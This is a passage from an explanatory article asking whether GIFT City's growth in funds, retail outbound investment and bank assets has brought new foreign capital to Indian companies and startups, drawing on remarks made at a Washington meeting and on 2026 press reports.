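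Riccardo Puliti of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, said at the Washington meeting that the corporation had invested close to $400 million in funds that use GIFT City. It had invested in India for decades before the centre existed, so, as with SIDBI's backing for venture funds, the total does not show how much extra money reached India.

Some of the centre's business is Indian money going abroad. Its retail funds had attracted $173 million from 16,243 investors by the end of September, an average of about $10,700 each. Business Standard's *GIFT City retail fund investments, investor base nearly double in Q2 FY27* (2026) attributes the funds' growth to demand for global exposure. These funds help savers in India own American or European shares, but they do little for Indian founders.

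The banking figures are larger and even less relevant to startups. Business Standard's *Banking assets in GIFT City jump 60% to $193 bn* (2026) reports that assets at GIFT City's banks rose by 60 per cent in three months to $193 billion. IANS's *GIFT City IFSC mobilises over $52.8 billion under RBI's dollar swap facility* (2026) reports that, by the end of August, the banks had paid out $52.8 billion under a special central bank facility for foreign-currency deposits by Indians living abroad. If most of that fell within the same three months, it accounts for more than half of the increase in assets, which was about $72 billion. The money can strengthen India's foreign currency reserves, but it is not investment in companies.

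Others at the Washington meeting had broader doubts. Johannes Zutt, the World Bank's vice-president for South Asia, questioned whether the incentives could last and whether the centre could attract professionals from around the world, who would want good schools, housing and hospitals. Krishna Srinivasan of the International Monetary Fund said foreign direct investment in India was "not very inspiring". GIFT City isn't solely responsible for that, since a weak world economy and trade disputes also discourage investors. But his remark suggests that the centre's rapid growth has not yet brought a comparable rise in foreign investment in Indian companies.

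Kaul said the next challenge was to attract substantially more international capital. Progress would be easier to judge if the regulator regularly published how much money came from investors who had never invested in India before, and from which countries.
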